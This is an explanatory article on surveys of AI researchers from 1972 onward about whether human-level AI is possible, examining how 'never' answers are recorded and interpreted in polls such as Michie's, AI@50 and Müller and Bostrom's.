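# What AI researchers believe about whether human-level AI is possible: the surveys from 1972 to 2026

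## What the surveys ask and how an answer of "impossible" is recorded

Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly what a human mind can do. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recall in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the field began in 1955 with the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Since 1972, researchers have polled one another on whether human-level AI will arrive, and mostly on when. Thousands have now answered. Some said it never will, and both sides of the argument over AI's dangers have cited these answers as evidence.

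The impossibility view, in the strict sense, is the belief that nobody can ever build human-level AI by any method. Researchers who hold this view will answer "never" to a question about dates, but so will some who don't, which is much of the reason disbelievers are hard to count.

### Four claims that sound alike

Reports of the surveys tend to run together four claims:

- Human-level AI is possible in principle.
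- Someone will in fact build it.
- Someone will build it by a given date, such as 2050.
- Present methods, enlarged and improved, will be enough to build it.

Anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible in principle has to reject everything on the list, but a researcher can reject parts of the list and still think it possible. One may expect that cost, law or loss of interest will keep people from building it. Another may be sure it is coming, but not until the 23rd century. A third may expect it within twenty years, but from a technique that nobody has invented yet.

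Doubt about present methods is the easiest of these positions to mistake for a belief that human-level AI is impossible. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research that drew on a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. A Live Science article, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, described the question as one about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but the question covered current approaches in general. Under either wording, a reader can't tell from the answer whether a respondent thinks some other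 approach could succeed.

### What the machine would have to do

Survey designers have often avoided the words "human-level AI". Müller and Bostrom found the notion elusive and expected it to put some respondents off, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as machine intelligence that matches or beats a typical human in most human professions. They wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to specify what "most" meant.

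The much larger surveys that began in 2016 kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A researcher might doubt that machines will beat people at every task, and at lower cost, yet expect a machine that handles most professions competently. An answer of "never" is therefore a weaker denial under the newer definition than under the older one.

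The same questionnaire has a separate set of questions on "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that respondents put FAOL more than sixty years later than the other target, although the two look nearly equivalent. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents should not give a later date just because they expect employers or governments to refuse the machines.

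Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Some surveys use the term without defining it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, take it to mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. They attribute only part of the disagreement among experts to differing definitions, because people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

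A superintelligence is a machine that greatly surpasses humans in nearly all fields. Someone who answers "never" to a question about superintelligence may still expect human-level AI and doubt only that machines will go so far beyond it.

### Two kinds of optimism

Writers on these surveys use "optimistic" in two senses. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, called a group of news readers more optimistic than Müller and Bostrom's respondents because the readers thought HLMI was nearly certain to arrive by 2060, while the respondents thought so only for 2075. Grace and colleagues use "net optimists" for respondents who think HLMI is more likely to have good results than bad ones.

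Feasibility optimism is the expectation that people can build human-level AI, or will build it soon. Outcome optimism is the expectation that human-level AI would be good for humanity if it were built. A person can consistently hold either view, both or neither.

Many enthusiasts believe that human-level AI is coming and that it will make people healthier and richer. Others expect it and fear the result. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered a 2016 poll by placing superintelligence more than 25 years away. The pollster, Oren Etzioni, treated such answers as a sign that experts saw no threat, but Dafoe and Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Russell was still worried. A person may also think human-level AI is impossible and regret it, or be glad because they think it would have been dangerous or would have taken away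 something people value in being human.

The usual survey questions cannot show whether someone who thinks HLMI is impossible is glad about it. Müller and Bostrom, like AI Impacts, told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer on that assumption, but the form gives them no way to add that the assumption is false and that this is good news.

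### The ways of answering

The simplest format is a choice among periods, with "never" as the last. In Etzioni's poll, AAAI asked 193 of its Fellows, researchers with long records in the field, a single question: when will we achieve superintelligence? AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) lists the choices as the next 10 years, the next 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years, and never. Walsh complained that such broad periods make the results hard to compare with those of other surveys. "More than 25 years" covers both a person who expects success in 2045 and one who expects it in 3000. A Fellow who chose "never" might think superintelligence is impossible, or might think that we could build it but won't.

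In a second format, respondents give dates for fixed probabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, and let them tick "never" for any of the three. A respondent who ticked "never" for 90% could still think HLMI probable, because the answer means only that their confidence does not reach 90% for any year, however distant. Walsh used the same three probabilities but gave a list of dates from 2025 to 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never".

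AI Impacts provided blank fields for entering a number of years and no "never" box, so respondents who thought HLMI would never arrive had to type that in. Grace and colleagues replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years in the 2023 data, and with the largest number any other respondent had given in the 2022 data. They then fitted a cumulative gamma distribution to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves into one aggregate forecast. Such a curve always approaches 100% over time, so the method can represent a denial of HLMI only as a very long delay. It has no separate quantity for the probability that HLMI never arrives.

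AI Impacts gave the other half of its respondents a third format, which fixes the dates and asks how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Respondents cannot answer "never" in this format. Someone who writes 0% for all three dates may think HLMI is impossible, or may expect it in a century.

Both formats of the HLMI question included the condition that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a respondent who expected a world war to end the research had to set that expectation aside. The FAOL question had no such condition.

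In a fourth format, respondents agree or disagree with a statement. This requires no dates, and it can directly measure how many think human-level AI is impossible if the statement is about possibility. If the statement is about what will happen this century or about present methods, disagreeing with it doesn't mean that a respondent thinks human-level AI is impossible.

Respondents can also give a probability for "never" itself. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the American public about whether AI could have experiences of its own, included a question about how likely it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, that such a system "will never exist". The same question about human-level AI would separate people who are certain of "never" from those who only lean toward it, although "will never exist" covers both what cannot happen and what people will choose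 not to do.

### Terms for reading the results

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Survey authors prefer it to the mean for dates because a date can be only a little too early but thousands of years too late. The Müller and Bostrom questionnaire offered dates up to the year 5000, and a few answers that late move the mean far into the future.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. It was 41% in Etzioni's poll and 31% in Müller and Bostrom's, whose four groups ranged from 10% to 65%. Grace and colleagues had a rate of 15% in 2023, which they consider normal for a large survey of experts. A low rate biases the result only if the people who didn't reply think differently from those who did, which is called non-response bias.

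That bias is a particular worry here because people who find the idea of human-level AI confused have little reason to spend time predicting when it will arrive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI for decades, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and told them that it was biased and "a waste of time", so their data did not include a "never" from him. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague about the survey's subject.

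A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to the two formats with blank fields. Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away when they gave dates for fixed probabilities, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed dates. Wording may also suggest an idea to respondents. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, argues that asking how likely AI is to cause human extinction promotes the idea that AI is such a threat.

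### An invented example: ten researchers

In this invented example, a pollster questions ten researchers in 2026, and all ten reply. Two think human-level AI is impossible. Three think it is possible but unlikely, and each gives a 30% chance that anyone will ever build it. Five think it is likely. Three of them put the chance at 95% and two at 80%. When asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, these five name 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2150.

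| Question put to the ten | Answer that looks like disbelief | Apparent disbelievers |
|---|---|---|
| In which period will it arrive? | "Never" | 5 |
| By what year is there a 10% chance? | "Never" | 2 |
| By what year is there a 50% chance? | "Never" | 5 |
| By what year is there a 90% chance? | "Never" | 7 |
| How likely is it within 40 years? | 0% | 3 |
| How likely is it within 40 years? | Below 50% | 6 |
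| "It is possible in principle." | Disagree | 2 |
| "Someone will build it." | Disagree | 5 |
| "Present methods will be enough to build it." | Disagree | 5 to 10 |
| How likely is it that it will never exist? | 100% | 2 |

In the question about periods, "never" is the nearest fit for the three researchers who think human-level AI is possible but expect that nobody will build it. The table counts them as choosing it, but if they choose the last dated period because they are not certain, the count drops to two. When there is a "never" box beside each probability, these three can name a year for a 10% chance but not for 50%. The two researchers at 80% can name a year for 50% but not for 90%, so the seven who tick "never" for 90% include people who think human-level AI is likely. The three zeros for the next 40 years come from the two who think it impossible and the one who expects it around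 2150, while the three who think it unlikely write small figures such as 5%.

The treatment of "never" also changes the headline date. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages. Under that rule, five dates remain for the 50% question, with a median of 2050 and a mean of 2069. A newspaper could then report that experts expect human-level AI by mid-century, even though half the group thinks it will probably never exist. If the pollster instead places each "never" after the latest date, the middle of the ten answers falls between 2150 and "never", so the group has no median year.

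Finally, suppose the two people who think human-level AI is impossible find the questionnaire silly and delete it. The response rate is still high, at 80%. Three of the eight answers to the question about periods are now "never", but none comes from someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible.

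## 1950 to 2011: early doubts and the first small polls

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend the next summer at Dartmouth College on a "study of artificial intelligence". They based the plan on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They thought one summer might bring a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

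The conjecture claims that people can describe intelligence exactly and that a machine can carry out anything described exactly. The second claim had solid support, because Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that one general-purpose machine can imitate any other, given a full description of it. Shannon repeated the point at a 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. Shannon argued that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation might run very slowly, and it would first require a complete description of the brain, which nobody could provide.

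Doubt was common in these years, but nobody measured how common. In 1950 Turing predicted that machines would come to answer questions much as people do, and replied to a list of objections, including the mere hope that machines cannot think. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the mathematician Good (1962) recalled that most scientists at the time disagreed with Turing because of what Good called "biological induction".

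At the 1961 panel, Shannon also described a chart by his friend, the mathematician Ed Moore, that arranged computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled the brain. At one end were people who saw computers as glorified slide rules, and at the other were people who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had placed Shannon slightly past the middle, toward the second group. Shannon thought many of the differences came from a simple confusion, because some people were thinking of the computers then in daily use, others of the experimental programs, and others of future machines.

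A few critics argued that human-level AI was strictly impossible. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine could be intelligent. The theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser could find no answer in the book to the obvious objection that if the theorem doesn't prevent brains from being intelligent, there is no reason it should prevent machines from being so.

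### Dreyfus's argument

Hubert Dreyfus made a better case, first in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND, and then in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He traced the confidence of AI researchers to four assumptions: that the brain works like a network of on-off switches, that the mind handles information by following rules, that people can state everything they know in formal terms, and that the world consists of facts that make sense independently of one another. The third is close to the Dartmouth conjecture. Dreyfus's case against it runs roughly as follows:

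1. A digital computer handles separate pieces of information according to exact rules, so its programmers must put everything that intelligence requires into that form.
2. What a fact means, and whether it matters, depends on the situation.
3. Programmers can describe the situation with more facts, and add rules for picking out the relevant ones. But someone has to interpret those facts and rules too, and any further rules for doing so raise the same problem.
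4. People escape this regress because they are always in some situation already. Their bodies, needs and upbringing give them a sense of what matters before they state any facts.
5. A computer that has only facts and rules lacks this sense, and programmers can't supply it by adding more facts and rules.

AI researchers knew this difficulty well. Donald Michie, who headed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University, illustrated it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) with an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one version, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". In the other, they refuse it "because they advocated revolution". Readers see at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second. Michie concluded that a program would need a network of knowledge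 covering almost every part of social and political life. If Dreyfus was right, such a network would only postpone the problem, because the program would still have to find the relevant piece of knowledge.

Dreyfus also responded to the point that brains obey physical laws. He argued that planets move according to equations without solving them, and that people may likewise behave in ways a scientist can describe by a rule without following that rule themselves. This leaves open the possibility of a machine that simulates the brain's physics, atom by atom if necessary, though Dreyfus thought that impractical.

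The regress in the third step threatens programs whose knowledge somebody has written down. It's less clear whether the regress applies to a machine that learns from experience what is relevant. Shannon had already suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component does an easily described job.

Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, judged the 1965 report largely correct about the AI of its day, and for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when, as other passages make clear, he meant a digital computer programmed by the methods of the time. Dreyfus's wording puts him among those who think human-level AI impossible, but he mostly argued that expanding and improving those methods would not be enough.

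### The Lighthill report

The best-known attack of the period came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician whom Britain's Science Research Council had asked to review the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from four other scientists, including Michie.

Lighthill divided the research into three kinds. He saw some value in practical automation and in computer models of the nervous system, although both had fallen short of expectations. He was most critical of the work meant to connect them, which mostly involved building robots with general abilities. He argued that the main cause of failure was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows far faster than the size of the problem, so methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones.

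Michie agreed about the obstacle, which he called the "natural enemy" of the AI worker, but thought stored knowledge could overcome it. He cited DENDRAL, a program that identifies organic compounds from laboratory measurements. One ether had 11,428,365 theoretically possible molecular structures. DENDRAL used its stored theory of chemical stability and data from a mass spectrometer to reduce these to 22,366. With one more kind of measurement, it reduced them to a single structure.

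Lighthill was judging some 25 years of AI research and its prospects over the next 25, not whether human-level AI is possible in principle. He quoted with disbelief scientists who expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. In a BBC television debate against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory, he called the general-purpose robot a mirage. That sounds more final, but he still based it on the field's record.

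According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on the report when it ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Leading researchers still held the conjecture. McCarthy opened his 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, by stating that it would ultimately be possible to build artificial intelligences capable of any intellectual task humans can do.

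### Michie's poll of 1972

Michie's February 1973 article in *Nature* contains the earliest known poll of researchers about human-level AI. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to develop a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie presented their answers in a graph near the end of the article, but only as a sample of subjective opinion, because he thought nobody yet had an objective basis for a forecast.

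Michie gave almost no other details. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes the respondents as people attending a lecture series at University College London, but Michie mentions those lectures only as the origin of his article.

The results have caused some confusion. Müller and Bostrom list five values from the graph: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62%, so more than a third of the respondents seem to be missing, and a reader might suppose they answered "never".

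The five values are most likely numbers of people, not percentages. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Katja Grace, who later led the largest surveys of AI researchers, counted 63 respondents to the question, one more than the values' sum of 62. Muehlhauser took his percentages from a table in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, which appears to cover the same poll. His percentages are close to those obtained by dividing each of the five values by 62.

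| Years until human-level computing | Müller and Bostrom's values, added up | As a share of 62 people | Muehlhauser's percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 18 | 29% | 27% |
| More than 20, up to 50 | 19 | 31% | 32% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% | 42% |

Groups of 16, 19 and 25 people, 60 in all, would produce Muehlhauser's percentages exactly, so the accounts may differ by only two people in the first row. Depending on the count, between four and seven of the 67 are missing, and Michie did not explain why. They presumably skipped the question, and their views are unknown.

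The graph has no category for "never". Respondents who thought human-level AI impossible could have chosen "more than 50 years" or left the question blank, but so could those who expected it in 2050. About 30 of the 67 respondents did one or the other, so the share who thought it impossible could be anywhere from zero to about 45%.

Michie's survey is more informative about optimism. The best-known forecasts of the period were bold. Good guessed in 1962 that machine intelligence would grow explosively in 1978. Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Most of Michie's respondents were far more cautious. Their median answer was 50 years, which pointed to 2022, and Grace observed in 2015 that almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. In AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and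 Contemporary AI Predictions*, Michie's median is the third most distant of eleven surveys, and the other ten date from 2005 or later. The comparison is rough because respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected success in 35 years may have rounded up.

The same people answered two questions about consequences. Most thought that reaching the goals of machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. Asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half of those who replied considered it "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial" and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie published no cross-tabulation, so it is unclear how many respondents expected culture to benefit but also worried about a takeover.

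The takeover question fit with other discussions among AI researchers in 1972. That June, Michie brought a group of researchers, including McCarthy, to Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, uses archival records to describe how they predicted dangers from machines of human-comparable intelligence but put off acting until the machines were more capable, maintaining that it was too early to speculate. Powell considers this disingenuous and attributes it partly to fear for their funding. Researchers who called the risk "negligible" in the poll may therefore also have had reasons apart from the evidence, but this is a guess that Powell's account of the meeting does not test.

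### The vote at Dartmouth in 2006

Muehlhauser knows of no other poll of experts on human-level AI until 2005. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early forecasts had embarrassed the field. The enthusiasm of the 1980s was mainly for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task.

In 2006 researchers returned to Dartmouth for AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the original workshop. McCarthy told the audience that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than its founders had thought. Over three days the participants answered 39 multiple-choice questions on wireless voting devices. The organizers, James Moor and Carey Heckman, never published the results but gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed three of the questions from the first day. The table below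 merges the shorter periods.

| The earliest that... | Within 50 years | Later | Never | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machines will simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 23 (19%) | 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) | 123 |
| we will understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 44 (49%) | 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) | 89 |
| we will understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 51 (46%) | 44 (40%) | 15 (14%) | 110 |

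The first question repeats the 1955 conjecture almost word for word, but it drops "in principle" and is about what machines will do. Two fifths of the people at a gathering in honour of AI answered that machines never would. Writers who want to show that experts doubt human-level AI could easily cite this startling figure.

Sampling error is the smallest of the poll's problems. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of answers. Here p is 0.41 and n is 123, so the margin is about 9 percentage points, which puts the true share between 32% and 49%. But the formula assumes that the voters were a random sample of some larger population, such as all AI researchers, when they were just the people who came to Dartmouth and pressed a button.

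According to Müller and Bostrom, the audience included all the living participants of the 1956 meeting, many other prominent researchers, a few theoreticians, and a group of graduate students whose attendance was funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Muehlhauser suspected that many of the voters were college students rather than experts, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats this doubt. The counts don't separate students from experts, so the share of experts who chose "never" could be far from the overall 41%. If half the voters were students and two thirds of them chose "never", only about 15% of the other voters did. If students were instead less likely than experts to choose "never", the share among experts would be higher than 41%.

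Muehlhauser's other doubt is that some voters may have taken "every other aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. A person who believes that machines will do any job a human can do, but will never have experiences, could then answer "never" without doubting human-level AI in the sense of the later surveys. But the word "simulate" was a reason for such a person not to answer "never", since a machine might simulate the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. Nobody knows how the voters weighed the two phrases.

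The answers about the brain make such a reading more plausible. Only 14% thought that we would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, whereas 50 people had answered "never" to the first question. If the 110 people who voted on the brain question were all among the 123 who voted on the first, at most 13 of those 50 skipped the brain question and at most 15 answered "never" again. In that case, at least 22 people expected us to learn enough about the brain to simulate thought, but expected that no machine would ever simulate every aspect of intelligence.

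Views about consciousness could explain that combination, as could the belief that thought is only one part of intelligence, or that people will gain the knowledge and not use it. Judging by their answers, these 22 or more voters did not believe that the brain will always be too mysterious to copy. The 21% who said "never" about the brain's basic operations are harder to interpret, because so few people (89) voted on that question that there may be no such overlap.

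### Polls among people who want to build it

The next two polls took place at meetings that drew a very different audience. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at a conference for researchers who pursue AGI directly, and they published the results in 2011. Respondents filled in paper forms that were not anonymous, and Müller and Bostrom could not establish the response rate. Eighteen of the 21 also answered follow-up questions by email.

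Baum and the two Goertzels asked about several milestones. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that a machine could pass a nine-year-old's school exams by 2030, that one could pass the Turing test (holding a written conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2040, and that one could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Most expected human-level AI in the coming decades.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran a similar poll at the Winter Intelligence Conference in 2011. It was anonymous, and 35 people replied, 41% of those invited. They gave dates for the same three probabilities of human-level AI that Müller and Bostrom later used, assuming no global catastrophe would halt progress. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050. Müller and Bostrom found this group slightly more cautious than the 2009 group, although many people attended both meetings.

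The contrast with AI@50 is sharp, probably mostly because the meetings attract different people. Someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible has little reason to attend a conference about building it, and less reason to join a field devoted to building it. Those who do attend often have careers that depend on success. In the 2009 poll they also signed their names to their answers, among colleagues with the same stake in the outcome.

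In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured the effect by putting the same questions to people at two mainstream AI conferences and at a joint meeting on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI conference. Attendees of the joint meeting gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. The survey doesn't show whether they are biased or, having thought about the question for longer, better informed. Either way, their answers don't reliably indicate what other AI researchers believe.

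Samples this small would measure a rare opinion poorly even without that problem. If Baum and the Goertzels had drawn their 21 respondents at random from all AI researchers, and none had thought human-level AI impossible, the true share who thought so could still have been as high as 13%. With 35 respondents, the limit would be 8%.

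## 2012 and 2013: the Müller and Bostrom survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford, wanted a broader sample than the audience of a single meeting. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups to fill in a short online questionnaire, and 170 did. Respondents could express disbelief in HLMI in several places, and the share who did ranges from 1% to 18% depending on which answers are counted.

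### Who answered

The four groups had different leanings:

- The philosophy group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organized and at which Dreyfus gave a keynote speech. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and many distrusted large claims of easy progress.
- The AGI group had attended two meetings in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence and its risks. Most did technical work and thought the field should return to its original, general aim.
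- The Greek group consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- The most-cited group consisted of the 100 living authors in AI with the most citations, according to Microsoft Academic Search. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

The table gives the median year by which each group saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI.

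| Group | Answered | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. Together with the philosophy group, it supplied two thirds of the answers, so most respondents had been to a meeting that one or both authors had organized or hosted. Scott Alexander later complained on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that the survey had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences". Including the AGI group does make the combined estimate earlier. The overall median for a 50% chance is 2040, the same as that group's, while the other three groups' medians are 2048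 or 2050.

Even so, the groups' answers were closer than their reputations suggest. The philosophy group, supposedly the sceptical one, gave a median date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was two years earlier than the most-cited researchers' date. Its scepticism may show up instead in the "never" answers, which these medians exclude.

### A definition that meant different things

Besides "human-level", Müller and Bostrom avoided "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", because each would have tied the questionnaire to a particular camp. Their own definition, a machine that matches a typical human in most professions, also had problems. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom had to persuade that person to answer.

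Respondents had more trouble with "most professions", according to their remarks, which the conference's website published as PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One anonymous respondent asked whether a separate system for each profession would count, and thought that if so, the target might already have been reached, depending on how one divides up the professions. J. Mark Bishop took the definition to require one system that masters most professions at the same time. He could not seriously imagine a machine doing that by following an algorithm, and he wrote that the wording forced him to answer "never", as it would even someone who expected machines to match people in particular, limited fields.

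These two respondents might have agreed about what every actual machine could do, even though their answers were as far apart as "already" and "never". Bishop cited Dreyfus, and his objection comes close to the view that human-level AI is impossible. But he objected to a particular kind of generality, and he allowed that machines might sometimes exceed human experts in narrow fields such as flying military drones.

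### What "never" means at 10%, 50% and 90%

Let *p* be the probability that a respondent gives to HLMI ever arriving. The probability they give to it arriving by any particular year cannot be higher than *p*.

So a respondent who ticks "never" beside 90% believes only that *p* is below 90%. Ticking it beside 50% means they think HLMI will probably not arrive, and beside 10%, that it almost certainly won't. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible puts *p* at zero and should tick "never" for all three.

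Two people ticked "never" at the 10% level, seven at 50% and 28 at 90%. If everyone who ticked it at one level also ticked it at every higher level, subtracting these counts gives the following breakdown of the 170 respondents.

| Chance that HLMI ever arrives | "Never" ticked at | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 10%, 50% and 90% | 2 | 1.2% |
| 10% to 50% | 50% and 90% | 5 | 2.9% |
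| 50% to 90% | 90% only | 21 | 12.4% |
| 90% or more | None | 142 | 83.5% |

The last row also includes anyone who left the question blank, a number that the authors don't report.

At the 90% mark, 28 people (16.5%) answered "never", but 21 of them thought HLMI was at least as likely as not to be developed eventually. They were not 90% sure, so the 16.5% is not the share of experts who think HLMI impossible.

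One of the comments shows how a person could reasonably decline to name a year at 90%. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers compared AI with David Hilbert's plan to mechanize mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel had proved his theorem. Kuipers took the theorem as an example of an unforeseen obstacle, not as a barrier to AI. A researcher who knows of no obstacle, but gives a 15% chance that there is one, should tick "never" at 90%.

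Even the two people at the 10% mark may not have thought HLMI impossible, since someone who gave it a 5% chance would have ticked the same boxes. Others may have doubted that anyone would want to build it. Dietterich, the former AAAI president, commented that he saw no incentives to create HLMI with broad abilities to act. Another respondent, C. D. Spyropoulos, doubted that digital machines could ever combine many different human abilities, but he thought biological computers might do much better, which frightened him. We can't tell from the comments which boxes either of them ticked, but neither claimed that no method could ever produce HLMI.

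### The thirty who ticked "no method"

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Respondents could tick any number of 17 options, such as cognitive science (the most popular, at 48%), neural networks and faster hardware. The last option was "No method will ever contribute to this aim", and 17.8% ticked it. The published percentages fit a total of 169 answers, so 17.8% was 30 people.

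Read literally, the statement that no method will ever contribute to HLMI implies that nobody will ever build it, except perhaps by accident. But only two people ticked "never" at 10%, so at least 28 of the 30 must have named a year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of existing, or skipped the question.

Tom Ziemke, another respondent, suggested one explanation in his comment. He complained that the list had no option for people who doubted that the aim would ever be achieved, and proposed adding one, along with a stronger option for people who were convinced it would not be. Without these, "no method" was the only item that expressed any doubt. Someone who gave HLMI a 60% chance might have ticked it to register reservations, then named years for 10% and 50% and ticked "never" at 90%. Thirty people ticked "no method" and 28 ticked "never" at 90%, so they could be largely the same people.

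Some respondents may also have read the option as "no single method". David Weinbaum wrote that no single discipline or approach would achieve HLMI, though he believed a large collaboration might. Anyone who ticked the option for that reason was giving an opinion about how to organize research.

It is also possible that many of the 30 thought HLMI impossible and left the dates blank because they found the question pointless. At least one person returned the form with a comment that they had no interest in the questions and no opinion about them. If all 28 left the dates blank because they thought HLMI impossible, the share who held that view could be as high as 18%.

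A table showing how the 30 answered the question about dates would settle the matter. The paper refers readers to the PT-AI website for the raw data, but the *ai polls* page there now contains only a citation of the paper.

Without the data, the 1.2% figure for "never" at 10% is a better guide to what these 170 people believed than the 17.8% figure for "no method". "Never" at 10% meant that the respondent thought the probability of human-level AI would never reach 10%, and respondents could instead enter any year up to 5000. "No method" was the last item in a list about something else, and a respondent could tick it for at least three reasons. The 17.8% is best treated as an upper limit on the share who thought human-level AI was impossible.

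### What leaving out "never" does to the dates

The averages include only respondents who named a year. Counting the "never" answers as later than any year would hardly change the medians for 10% and 50%, because each one moves the median by only half a place in the ranked answers. The two "never" answers for 10% would move it by one place, and the seven for 50% would move it by three and a half.

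Of the 170 respondents, 28 would not put the chance of HLMI as high as 90% for any year. Counting them would move the median 14 places later in the ranked answers. The published median of 2075 is the middle of the other 142 answers, so about 71 people were 90% confident of HLMI by that year. That is half of those who named a year, but only 42% of all 170. The paper's abstract gives the median estimate as "a nine in ten chance by 2075" without mentioning the 28.

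The median of all 170 answers would lie about three fifths of the way through the 142 dates. It must be 2075 or later, but calculating it exactly would require the raw data.

The mean is undefined if any answers are "never", because "never" isn't a number of years. The last column below shows the result of counting each "never" as the year 5000, the latest the form allowed.

| Chance of HLMI | Median | Mean | Mean with "never" as 5000 |
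|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2071 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 2201 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 2647 |

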